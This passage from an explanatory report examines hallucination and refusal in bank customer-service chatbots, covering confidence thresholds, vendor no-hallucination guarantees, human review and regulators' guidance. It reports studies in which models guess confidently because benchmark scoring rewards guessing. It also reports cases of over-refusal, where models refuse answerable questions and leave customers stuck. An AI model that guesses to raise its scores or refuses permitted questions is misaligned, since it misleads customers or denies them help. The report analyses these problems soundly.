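About a quarter of the chatbot-only group never opened the chatbot, so they saw no guidance. This explains only part of the gap, because even those who opened it and asked at least one follow-up question chose correctly just 40% of the time. Most people asked no follow-up questions. According to the annexes to the note, the chatbot's larger blocks of text may have been harder to use than the web page. Understanding fell most, by 6 percentage points, on a question about the Personal Savings Allowance. The chatbot had written the name in lower case and without its abbreviation, which may have made it harder to recognise.

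Participants who had seen the chatbot were still more likely to say they would use one for financial decisions, so a satisfaction survey could have missed the problem.

The experiment changed the wording and the layout together, so it can't show which caused the difference. It also covered only one product, and the participants had no money at stake. The note describes itself as research and sets no expectations for firms.

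The note doesn't name the model that wrote the chatbot's text, and the models it does name are old. In a separate pilot, the FCA team had November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write simple definitions of 241 financial terms, and FCA staff gave more than 90% of the responses at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion. A newer model might have written better text for the chatbot, and a model answering live could have asked what the customer needed. But the model's age matters less here than in a test of hallucination, because the researchers had already reviewed the text. The chatbot result is fair evidence that a chatbot limited to fixed questions can serve customers worse than an ordinary web page.

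### Refusal as a choice of threshold

Any system that can refuse needs a threshold, the minimum confidence at which it will answer. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions and its confidence matches how often it is right. It is 98% confident in 600 of its answers, 80% confident in 250 and 40% confident in 150. The last two columns of the table show scores based on one point for each correct answer, nothing for a refusal, and a penalty of either 1 or 9 points for each wrong answer.

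| Threshold | Answers sent | Wrong answers sent | Correct answers withheld | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 152 | 0 | 696 | −520 |
| 50% | 850 | 62 | 60 | 726 | 230 |
| 90% | 600 | 12 | 260 | 576 | 480 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% prevents 50 wrong answers but withholds another 200 correct ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right and *L* is the penalty for an error, answering is better than refusing when

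*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A bank might reasonably use the lower threshold for questions about opening hours and the higher one for those about early repayment charges.

The calculation depends on the confidence scores being right, so it doesn't help with an outdated charge that the model has learned thoroughly.

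### Why models guess

Many language models answer when they would do better to refuse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how developers train and score the models. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part of the argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the apparently easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. They prove that

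error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

The misclassification rate is how often the model's own probabilities would mislabel statements drawn from an even mix of true and false ones. |*V*| is the number of valid statements, |*E*| is the number of plausible false ones, and *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. A fact such as a birthday has hundreds of plausible wrong dates, so |*V*| / |*E*| is tiny, and *δ* is usually small after pretraining. A model that would mislabel 10% of such statements will therefore generate false ones roughly 20% of the time or more.

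Facts that follow no pattern are the hardest for a language model to tell from falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A single bank's repayment charge is similar, because a model couldn't work it out from anything else in the text. Giving the model the bank's tariff along with the question avoids most of this problem.

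The second part of the argument applies even when the model has documents. Later training could teach models to answer "I don't know", but developers compare models mainly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of guessing a figure correctly, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and refusing earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Even when a model can search documents, this scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

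OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and refused to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and refused 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold and that the penalty for a wrong answer depend on it. At a threshold of 75%, a correct answer would earn one point and a wrong answer would lose three, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 1.8 points on average.

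The pretraining result is a mathematical theorem, but the claim that test scores make hallucination persist is harder to prove, because nobody can rerun the industry's history with different tests. There are also other explanations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate models' replies often prefer confident answers, so training on their ratings can reward confident guessing regardless of how public tests are scored. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. OpenAI replies to such claims that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a model can refuse to answer. Both positions can be right, since a model could avoid all hallucination by refusing every question, but it would then be useless.

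### Whether models can follow a threshold

Later experiments suggest that telling a model the penalty for wrong answers doesn't make it refuse often enough. In a 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai's team asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions. The models refused more often when the stated penalty was higher. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored lower than they would have by refusing every question. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

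The team also tried a safeguard in which the model answered twice and refused if its answers disagreed. This cut errors but lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a penalty of one point per error, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a safeguard that a bank might want.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that smaller models respond more to the wording of an instruction than to the threshold in it. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they refused 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they refused 91%. Yet with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. A bank whose chatbot refused more often after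 a new instruction might wrongly conclude that the chatbot was weighing the risk.

Language models can estimate their own uncertainty well enough to be of some use. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B was more likely to refuse when its confidence was low. But when it was not told what confidence threshold to use, it kept answering until its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be far too low a cutoff for questions about bank charges.

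A bank can instead use separate software to compare the model's confidence with a threshold the bank chooses. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. The confidence scores still need adjusting to the bank's own questions. When Moon adjusted them on one set of general knowledge questions and applied them to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

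### What a no-hallucination guarantee covers

Some vendors promise banks that their chatbots won't hallucinate, though Hong Kong's securities regulator has urged caution about such products. In March 2026, Glia (2026), a US company that supplies customer service software to more than 700 banks and credit unions, announced a contractual guarantee that hallucinations would not reach their customers. It claimed its platform made harm from hallucinations "actually impossible".

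The guarantee rests on the same principle as RAL2M. A language model works out what the customer wants, but it doesn't write the answer in real time. If the software works as described, Glia can fairly promise that no customer will see text a model has just invented. But its announcement goes further, claiming that banks using the platform are "never sharing inaccurate information". CU Times (2026), a trade publication, also described the promise broadly, as covering incorrect or misleading AI-generated responses.

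Pre-approval alone can't support that wider promise. Staff can approve a wrong answer, or one that becomes wrong when a tariff changes. The model can also misinterpret the question. Glia gives its platform's "understanding rate" as more than 92% without defining the term. If it means the share of questions that the model interprets correctly, the model could misinterpret up to 8% of them. Some customers whose questions are misinterpreted might get a refusal or a transfer to a person, and others might get an approved answer to a different question.

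In July 2026 Glia added two less restrictive ways of answering. Banks can now choose among three modes for each topic:

- Strict Mode sends answers exactly as the bank approved them.
- Rephrase Mode lets the model reword an approved answer to suit the conversation.
- Compose Mode lets the model write a new answer from the bank's documents.

In its July announcement, Glia gives the guarantee only for Strict Mode. Compose Mode is a form of retrieval-augmented generation and carries the same risks. Rephrase Mode is safer, but a rephrased answer can still mislead customers by leaving something out. If the model shortened "2% of your balance, after taking off the free 10%" to "2% of your balance", the mortgage customer would expect to pay £4,000.

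The two announcements don't include the contract, but they define a hallucination as generative or agentic AI presenting "false or misleading information". On that wording, the guarantee would probably apply to the mortgage question as follows:

| What the customer receives | Cause | Would the guarantee cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Repayment is free" | The model invented it in Strict Mode | Yes, though the design should prevent it |
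| "The charge is 1%" | Staff approved it last year and didn't update it | Probably not, because people wrote it |
| "There is no charge" | The model chose the answer for tracker mortgages | Unclear, because the text is true but misleading here |
| "2% of your balance" | The model shortened an approved answer in Rephrase Mode | No promise in the announcement |

A bank should ask the vendor to settle the second and third cases in the contract, since those errors are the most likely to remain in Strict Mode. It should also ask what the vendor would pay, because neither announcement mentions compensation. Insurers have begun to back similar promises. GARP, an association of risk managers, reports that the insurance startup Armilla offers a performance guarantee for AI vendors, supported by a group of reinsurers. A bank may recover some of its losses through such contracts, but it is still responsible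 to its customer.

### When refusal does more harm

A chatbot's refusal is safe only if the customer can get the answer elsewhere. Customers have complained to the CFPB that chatbots sent them in circles, and the UK Consumer Duty forbids unreasonable barriers to making an enquiry. A bank that prevents hallucinations by having its chatbot refuse questions could therefore still breach its duties to customers.

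Blunt instructions can cause too many refusals. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain without adequate evidence eliminated hallucination in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but both models refused 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test had only 50 questions, so that figure is a rough estimate. Special training may not solve the problem either, since only 56% of refusals by one version of FinRAG-12B were correct.

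The threshold formula can take this harm into account. If a refusal costs the customer *R* points instead of nothing, the chatbot should answer when

*p* > (*L* − *R*) / (1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 9 for an error and 2 for a refusal, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. In the example of 1,000 questions, the chatbot should then send the 250 answers in which it is 80% confident, even though 50 of them are wrong. That is an uncomfortable result for questions about early repayment charges. The better remedy is to make refusals less inconvenient for the customer, for example by showing the relevant part of the tariff or passing the customer to someone who can answer. If a refusal causes almost no inconvenience, the bank can keep the threshold high.

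Refusals also affect some customers more than others. Staff write approved answers for the questions they expect, so the customers refused most often are likely to be those with unusual circumstances or unusual ways of describing them. Some of these customers need help more than most, and an average refusal rate can hide how often they are refused. A bank should therefore review a sample of refusals as well as a sample of answers, and record how often the right answer was already among the approved ones.

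## Human review and access to a person

When a chatbot refuses a question, or a checker holds back its answer, a bank employee often has to take over. Banks and regulators call this keeping a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase for three different arrangements: staff check each answer before the customer sees it, staff read a sample of answers afterwards, or the customer can leave the chatbot and talk to a person.

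### Three meanings of "human in the loop"

*Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, has a separate term for each arrangement. The board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its proposed practices are not binding. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical case in which the mortgage customer's chatbot gives the charge as £1,800 when it is £3,600.

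| Arrangement | FSB's closest term | What happens to the £1,800 answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every answer before it goes out | Human-in-the-loop | The customer never sees it, if the reviewer notices the error |
| Staff step in periodically or when something alerts them | Human-on-the-loop | The customer sees it and may get a correction later |
| The customer can appeal to a person | Contestability | The customer gets the right figure only by asking |

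*Humans in the loop won't fix AI hallucinations*, an article by the law firm Marks & Clerk, uses the phrase only for the first arrangement. It points out that auditing answers afterwards can reveal a systemic problem but may not undo the harm to a particular person.

The FSB suggests that a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. Oversight is much looser in its chatbot example, where the chatbot handles routine enquiries alone and staff get an alert only when software detects that a customer is frustrated or when there are more requests than the chatbot can handle. Shankar, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objected that such examples rely on the system being overseen, or another AI system, to alert a person. This is a serious weakness when the chatbot gives a wrong answer about charges, because a customer who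 reads that repayment costs £1,800 when it costs £3,600 has no reason to be frustrated, so no alert would go out.

### The HKMA's circular for banks

The HKMA's August 2024 circular on generative AI covers any customer-facing use by all authorized institutions, which are Hong Kong's banks and other deposit-takers. During "the early stage" of such a use, banks should keep a human in the loop. The HKMA explains this as keeping a person in control of decisions so that the model's outputs are "accurate and not misleading".

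It is unclear whether this means that staff must approve every answer. More plausibly, a bank needs close human control while it tests and launches a chatbot, and can relax that control as evidence of accuracy builds up. The sentence is part of a paragraph on validating models, and HKMA tells banks to match their approach to the risks. HKMA also lists customer chatbots among the likely uses of the technology, and a chatbot would be of little use if every reply had to wait for an employee. The stated purpose does support the stricter reading, because a person can hardly ensure that an answer is accurate without looking at it.

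The circular doesn't define the early stage or state how it ends. The phrase could refer to the first months of one bank's chatbot or to the whole industry's early experience. A bank that stopped reviewing answers would therefore need to be able to show its supervisor why it thought the early stage was over.

The HKMA also expects banks, during the same stage, to let customers opt out of generative AI and request human intervention "as far as practicable". A bank that can't offer an opt-out should give customers a way to request a review of AI decisions, or provide another measure with the same effect. The opt-out is more useful to the mortgage customer than the review, because they could use it before receiving an answer. To ask for a review, they would have to suspect a mistake, and the bank might argue that quoting a charge isn't a "decision".

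In the circular, the HKMA expects the board and senior management to remain accountable for what the AI does. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, an HKMA enforcement official, told banks at the 2026 Asian Financial Forum that the authority would never accept the excuse that a machine had caused a failure of internal controls. The HKMA register marks the circular as current, and later publications have added to it without replacing it. One of these, HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA's *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2026), opened the sandbox to securities, insurance and pension firms.

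### The SFC's circular for securities firms

The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), Hong Kong's securities regulator, issued a circular with more specific guidance on 12 November 2024, effective immediately. It applies to licensed corporations, such as brokers and fund managers, that use generative language models in their regulated activities, whether they built the models or bought them. Banks are not licensed corporations, so the circular affects a banking group mainly through any subsidiary that holds an SFC licence.

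The SFC generally regards giving clients investment recommendations, advice or research as a high-risk use. According to Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing (Non-Cybersecurity) AI Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024), a firm with a high-risk use must:

- validate and monitor the model to improve its factual accuracy
- have a person review the output for factual accuracy before relaying it to the user
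- test whether rewording a question changes the output
- tell clients, every time they use the system, that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate

For other chatbots that clients use, the firm must still display a prominent warning but need not repeat it at each interaction. The SFC wants the repeated warning as well as human review, so it evidently doesn't regard review as sufficient by itself. Debevoise adds that firms should keep testing a high-risk model even if a person reviews its output.

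The SFC also noted that products marketed as eliminating hallucination have limitations, and it told firms to assess how reliable these products are before adopting them. A firm considering a guarantee like Glia's would therefore have to assess the product itself, and it would remain accountable for the output whatever the vendor had promised.

The SFC allows some flexibility in the review requirement case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI*, which points out that having a person check everything may be impractical for some work, such as monitoring staff communications. Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024) also reports that the flexibility depends on the use, and that the SFC will be pragmatic because firms may need time to update their procedures. The SFC is more cautious about AI agents and, according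 to Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI Language Models*, warned firms against relying too heavily on workflows in which human supervision is hard to build in.

The circular is guidance on how firms can meet their existing obligations, but one of those is a binding rule to notify the SFC of significant changes to their business. The SFC expects firms planning a high-risk use to comply with this rule. The circular was still in use in July 2026, when Mayer Brown (2026) reported that a new SFC circular on cybersecurity referred firms to both the earlier circular and the notification rule. Licensed corporations must also disclose their use of generative AI in an annual questionnaire, according to Conventus Law.

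| | HKMA, August 2024 | SFC, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Banks and other deposit-takers | Licensed corporations |
| When a person should be involved | Early stage of any customer-facing use | High-risk uses, with no time limit |
| What the person does | Keeps control of the decision-making process | Reviews factual accuracy before the user sees the output |
| Customer's access to a person | Opt-out as far as practicable, or a review | Not among the high-risk measures |
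| Main flexibility | In proportion to risk | Case by case |

If the mortgage customer asks their bank's chatbot about the repayment charge, only the HKMA's circular applies. If they ask a licensed broker's chatbot which shares to sell to pay that charge, an employee should normally check the reply before the customer sees it.

### The EU right to human intervention

EU law gives some customers a right to reach a person. Directive 2023/2673, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2011/83/EU as regards financial services contracts* (2023), covers financial contracts that consumers conclude at a distance, for example through an app. If the firm uses online tools, the consumer has "a right to request and to obtain human intervention at the pre-contractual stage". After the contract is concluded, the right continues only "in justified cases". The firm must provide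 this help in the same language as the information it gave before the contract.

The preamble, which helps courts interpret the directive, names chatbots among these tools. It says help from a person should be free and available during the firm's business hours before the contract is agreed. For requests made after that, it gives renewing a contract, major difficulties for the consumer and a need for further explanation of the terms as examples of justified cases, provided that the request doesn't place an undue burden on the firm. In a dispute, the firm has to prove that it complied.

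Member states had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026. Someone opening a savings account through a bank's app can now insist on talking to a person before agreeing to the terms.

The mortgage customer probably can't rely on the directive. If another EU law already has rules on explaining a product to consumers before they sign, only those rules apply. The preamble lists the laws on mortgages, investments and insurance as examples. When a contract leads to a series of similar operations, the directive covers only the initial agreement, so a customer doesn't gain a new right to speak to a person with each deposit or withdrawal.

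Inside Privacy's *Transparency and Disclosure Obligations for AI Chatbots in Consumer Interactions* notes that the Consumer Credit Directive also guarantees a right to human intervention. But as of June 2025, consumers had no general right across all industries to insist on speaking to a person when dealing with a chatbot, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025).

A customer's right to reach a person guarantees only that contact. It doesn't require the firm to check what the chatbot has already told the customer, and customers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to ask for help. If the chatbot quoted a charge from last year's tariff, an employee who consults the same tariff will repeat the mistake.

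### What review costs

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes about 8,300 hours. If each full-time employee spends 140 hours a month checking, the bank needs 60 of them.

The bank could instead have staff check only the answers its software flags. In the earlier example, the checker flagged 67,000 of the million answers, and reviewing those takes about 560 hours, or the work of four employees.

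A reviewer can read a short answer and compare it with a passage displayed beside it in thirty seconds, but probably needs longer to find the right tariff, look up the balance and calculate the charge. The table therefore also shows the staff needed if each check takes three minutes.

| What staff check | Answers a month | Staff at 30 seconds each | Staff at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 1,000,000 | 60 | 357 |
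| Flagged answers | 67,000 | 4 | 24 |
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

These figures assume that reviewers are never idle, but customers don't spread their questions evenly through the day. A million answers a month is about 1,400 an hour on average, which would keep 12 reviewers busy at 30 seconds per answer. If the busiest hour brought three times as many questions, the bank would need about 35 reviewers on duty or customers would have to wait. Reviewing a sample afterwards avoids this problem because nobody is waiting for the result.

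Checking only flagged answers saves much work, but reviewers never see the errors that the software missed. In the same example, 20,000 of the million answers were wrong and the checker flagged 18,000 of them. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of the wrong answers they see. If they check everything, 4,000 wrong answers reach customers. If they check only the flagged answers, 5,600 reach customers, including 3,600 that the reviewers miss and 2,000 that the software missed. Checking everything would therefore stop 1,600 more errors, but the bank would need 56 more people to do it.

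Checking only the flagged answers could even work better, because reviewers may catch a larger share of the errors among them. About one flagged answer in four is wrong, compared with one in 50 of all answers. Psychologists have found that people miss what they are searching for, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, more often when it is rare. If reviewers who checked every answer caught only half the errors, 10,000 wrong answers would reach customers, and the review would cost 15 times as much as checking only the flagged answers.

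However, a checker that relies on last year's tariff will not flag any answer of £1,800, so reviewers will not see those answers. A bank that reviews flagged answers should also review a random sample of the others and check them against a tariff that staff obtain separately.

### How well people catch errors

Direct evidence about bank staff is scarce, but studies of other readers suggest that people often miss errors in fluent text, even in subjects they know well. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts assessed a model's answers to scholarly questions. Before they had guidance on what to look for, only one to three of them mentioned any specific type of hallucination. They rarely noticed false details in citations, and one did so only because the error was in their own name. After they received a list of possible errors, five found false citation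 details. The sample was very small, and looking at the answers a second time may also have helped.

Students described a similar pattern in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026). They noticed obvious errors, such as nonexistent references, in familiar subjects, but the study suggests they missed subtler ones in complex or unfamiliar subjects. The evidence comes from the students' own accounts, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

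Customer service employees have an advantage over these students because they answer questions about the same few products every day. An employee who knows the bank's charges might immediately recognise that "Repayment is free" is wrong. The £1,800 answer is harder to catch because the employee may remember last year's rate and find the figure familiar.

In scientific publishing, language models have invented references that ended up in published conference papers, so the papers' reviewers evidently missed some. Two large AI conferences, ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026, used software to check references and passed the suspicious ones to human reviewers. *CiteAnchor* (2026) argues that this helps only if the software shows why it flagged a reference and supplies source records so that reviewers can check its decision. The same should hold in a bank, where a reviewer who sees only a warning symbol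 beside £1,800 would have to investigate from scratch.

There is less evidence that showing a source makes people catch errors. The study by Ding and colleagues suggests that people trust an answer more when it has a citation, but less if they check the citation. Reviewers should therefore see the relevant sentence of the tariff beside each answer, so that the comparison is hard to skip. The expert group's results also support giving reviewers a short list of questions, such as whether the tariff is current and whether it includes an exception.

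None of these studies shows what share of errors bank staff would catch while working quickly, so a bank has to measure this itself. The approval rate is a poor measure, because if 98% of answers are right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will make the correct decision 98% of the time. The FSB suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an AI agent's recommendations unchanged, and rewarding staff for the quality of their decisions.

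A more direct test is to plant known wrong answers in the reviewers' queue and make sure none can reach a customer. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 such answers, their true catch rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. The planted errors should include outdated and incomplete answers as well as obvious inventions, or the test will overstate the catch rate.

Review can also fail after the reviewer has found the mistake. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* describes a Florida lawyer whose AI tool had invented some of the legal authorities cited in a court document. The lawyer told the appeal court that they had spotted and fixed the errors before filing, but the court received the old version. A bank can prevent this by having its software send only the exact text the reviewer approved and require new approval for any change.

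Executives at the Bank of England and the FSB have suggested that keeping a firm accountable for the whole process matters more than checking individual outputs, according to the Risk.net article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. This is persuasive for errors with a common cause. For example, making one employee responsible for replacing old tariffs could prevent thousands of wrong answers that reviewers would otherwise have to catch one at a time.

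### Whether a chatbot should draft for staff instead

A cautious bank might let its chatbot write only to employees, who would check each draft and answer the customer themselves. This arrangement arguably meets the bank's duties better than a chatbot that answers directly, because an employee can notice that the customer has misunderstood something, ask a question and correct the draft before it does any harm. It also appears to match what the SFC asks of firms with high-risk uses, since a person reviews the output before relaying it.

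However, a misstated charge misleads the customer just as much if an employee sends it, so the important measure is how many errors reach customers. Suppose 2% of the drafts are wrong and busy employees catch half of them. One customer in 100 then gets a wrong answer. In the earlier example, a chatbot that answered directly, with a checker, sent about one wrong answer in 500. Employees who caught half the errors left by that checker would reduce this to about one in 1,000, if their mistakes were unrelated to the checker's.

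An employee's approval also does little to make an answer verifiable if they did not check a source. The customer receives the same unsupported £3,600 figure, and may trust it more because a named person sent it. If the employee checks the figure against the current tariff and the system records which version they used, the bank can later show why it believed the answer was right.

Having a chatbot draft replies for staff doesn't necessarily give customers real access to a person. A customer who opts out of generative AI but then receives generated text pasted into the chat by an employee has not really opted out. Human intervention under the EU directive is meant to help the consumer understand the contract, so it is doubtful that an employee who may only read out the chatbot's wording would qualify. Employees need the time and authority to disagree with the draft.

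It is also not always clear which rules apply to a drafting tool. The HKMA wrote its circular for customer-facing uses, so a bank could argue that it doesn't cover a tool used only by staff. That argument is weak if staff send the tool's sentences to customers almost unchanged. DigiconAsia advises firms covered by the SFC's circular to be ready to apply the stricter measures to any system that might be seen as high-risk.

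Drafting also costs more. If a million customers a month need a reply and each draft takes 30 seconds to check, the bank needs the same 60 reviewers as before. Drafting makes most sense for questions that are unusual, expensive to get wrong or dependent on the customer's circumstances. The mortgage customer's question is expensive to get wrong but has a fixed formula, so a calculator linked to the current tariff would be more dependable than either a chatbot or an employee checking its draft. The employee would be more useful if the customer then asks whether repaying the loan now is a good idea.

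## Testing a chatbot before and after launch

Human reviewers and automatic checkers judge one answer at a time, so a bank has to test the whole system to learn how often it goes wrong. Validation is testing by people independent of the developers to find out whether the chatbot is fit for its stated use. Monitoring is continued measurement once customers are using it. A bank needs both because a chatbot that passed every test can start giving wrong answers if the tariff or the model changes.

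### The revised US guidance

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued new guidance on model risk, the financial harm that can follow when a bank relies on a model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the agencies' main guidance of 2011, usually called SR 11-7, and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the change to them in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that also withdrew a handbook for examiners and a 1997 document on credit scoring.

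The guidance divides validation into three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, concerns whether the design suits the purpose. A validator of the mortgage chatbot might ask why a language model calculates the early repayment charge when a calculator could do it. The second, outcomes analysis, compares the model's output with what turned out to be true, which for a chatbot means comparing its answers with the tariff. The third, ongoing monitoring, checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or market conditions change.

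A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If it has an urgent reason to launch earlier, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to force a change. A bank should also validate models it buys, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

All of this would suit a bank chatbot well, but the agencies left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so the guidance doesn't cover a repayment calculator or a rule-based bot. It is slightly odd that the guidance excludes a chatbot that writes its own answers but probably covers a conventional program that estimates which stored answer best matches a question, since that program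 can't invent a sentence. It is unclear whether the guidance applies if a large language model does the matching, as in RAL2M.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can apply to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. Credit unions have a different supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, has recommended that this supervisor extend its model risk guidance to more of the models credit unions use. GAO has also asked Congress to consider letting the supervisor examine credit unions' technology suppliers. Many credit unions buy their chatbots, so the power to examine suppliers may matter more to their customers than broader guidance.

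The guidance doesn't bind even the banks within its scope. The agencies write that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), says more carefully that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the guidance explains that the agencies can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. For a chatbot, the binding duties are therefore the same as before April, including the ban on deceptive acts and the rules on records. The agencies also expect banks to use their own risk management to determine controls for any tool that the guidance leaves out.

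### Room to innovate or a gap

Some see the exclusion as room to innovate. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association had asked the federal government for a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to model risk in its *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025). There is also a reasonable technical case for the exclusion. The agencies wrote their guidance for models that produce numbers, such as the probability that a borrower will default, and a bank could waste much effort trying to apply it to a chatbot's sentences. But the association had also asked the government to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI, and the agencies removed the guidance for generative AI without explaining what should replace it.

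American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes a gap in the guidance that leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That figure is weak evidence about banks, since hardly anyone was using generative chatbots in 2021 and almost any later number of lawsuits would look like enormous growth.

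A second article, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies are not stepping back. It says they excluded generative AI because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that existing expectations still apply in the meantime. Banking Exchange's *US banking regulators step up scrutiny of AI adoption* gives this some support, as it describes regulators gathering information about banks' use of AI under existing frameworks, including those for model risk and consumer protection.

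The exclusion makes little difference to a bank's legal position, because the guidance wouldn't have bound the bank anyway. It matters more inside the bank, where a validator who wants to delay a launch can no longer cite an official text that clearly applies. A large bank will probably apply the old methods out of habit. "Gap" is a better description for a small bank that buys its chatbot and has no validation team, because it has lost the most obvious place to look for advice.

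The agencies may still fill this gap. In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering model risk in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. It is unclear whether they had done so by early December. The request would ask the public for evidence and views but impose no duties, and any new guidance would take longer.

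### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

Britain has no comparable exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk guidance for banks, SS1/23, defines models broadly enough to include some that output text. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists it among the main UK documents relevant to AI. The guidance applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The FCA relies on the Consumer Duty and its other existing rules.

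The FCA published examples of good and poor AI practice on 19 October 2026 to make those rules easier to apply. Firms had found it hard to tell what the rules required of new uses of AI, and a parliamentary committee had recommended comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the examples cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. They deal with testing results across customer groups, making someone responsible, and preparing for a service to fail. They introduce no new requirements (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). Firms remain responsible for AI that other companies supply, and O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on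 AI providers*, reported the regulator's concern about firms that depend too much on those companies.

Testing across customer groups is the most useful of these points for a chatbot, because a low overall error rate can hide a serious problem in one group. Suppose 2% of customers write in a second language and the chatbot misquotes the charge to one in 20 of them. Those errors would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, and a bank could easily overlook them.

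Two earlier FCA reviews, neither specifically about AI, also show what the regulator looks for. One examined how well customers understand firms' communications. Good practice included testing communications before and after launch and measuring what worked for different groups, while weak evidence of testing was among the faults, according to Financial Institutions News. The other, published in July 2026, examined how firms monitor results for customers. CMS's *FCA Review* (2026) describes it as covering strategy, data and testing, and governance. A small firm can use a short list of indicators if it can show how it finds and deals with harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026).

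Lawyers disagree about how much the October examples help. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, thinks they do little to clarify what the FCA expects, but Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Latham also expects closer scrutiny. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports lawyers' warnings of enforcement over failings that the regulator found at more than 200 firms. The examples add no requirements, so they can't set a binding maximum error rate for a chatbot, and a bank still has to choose its own and be ready to defend it.

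### AI Live Testing

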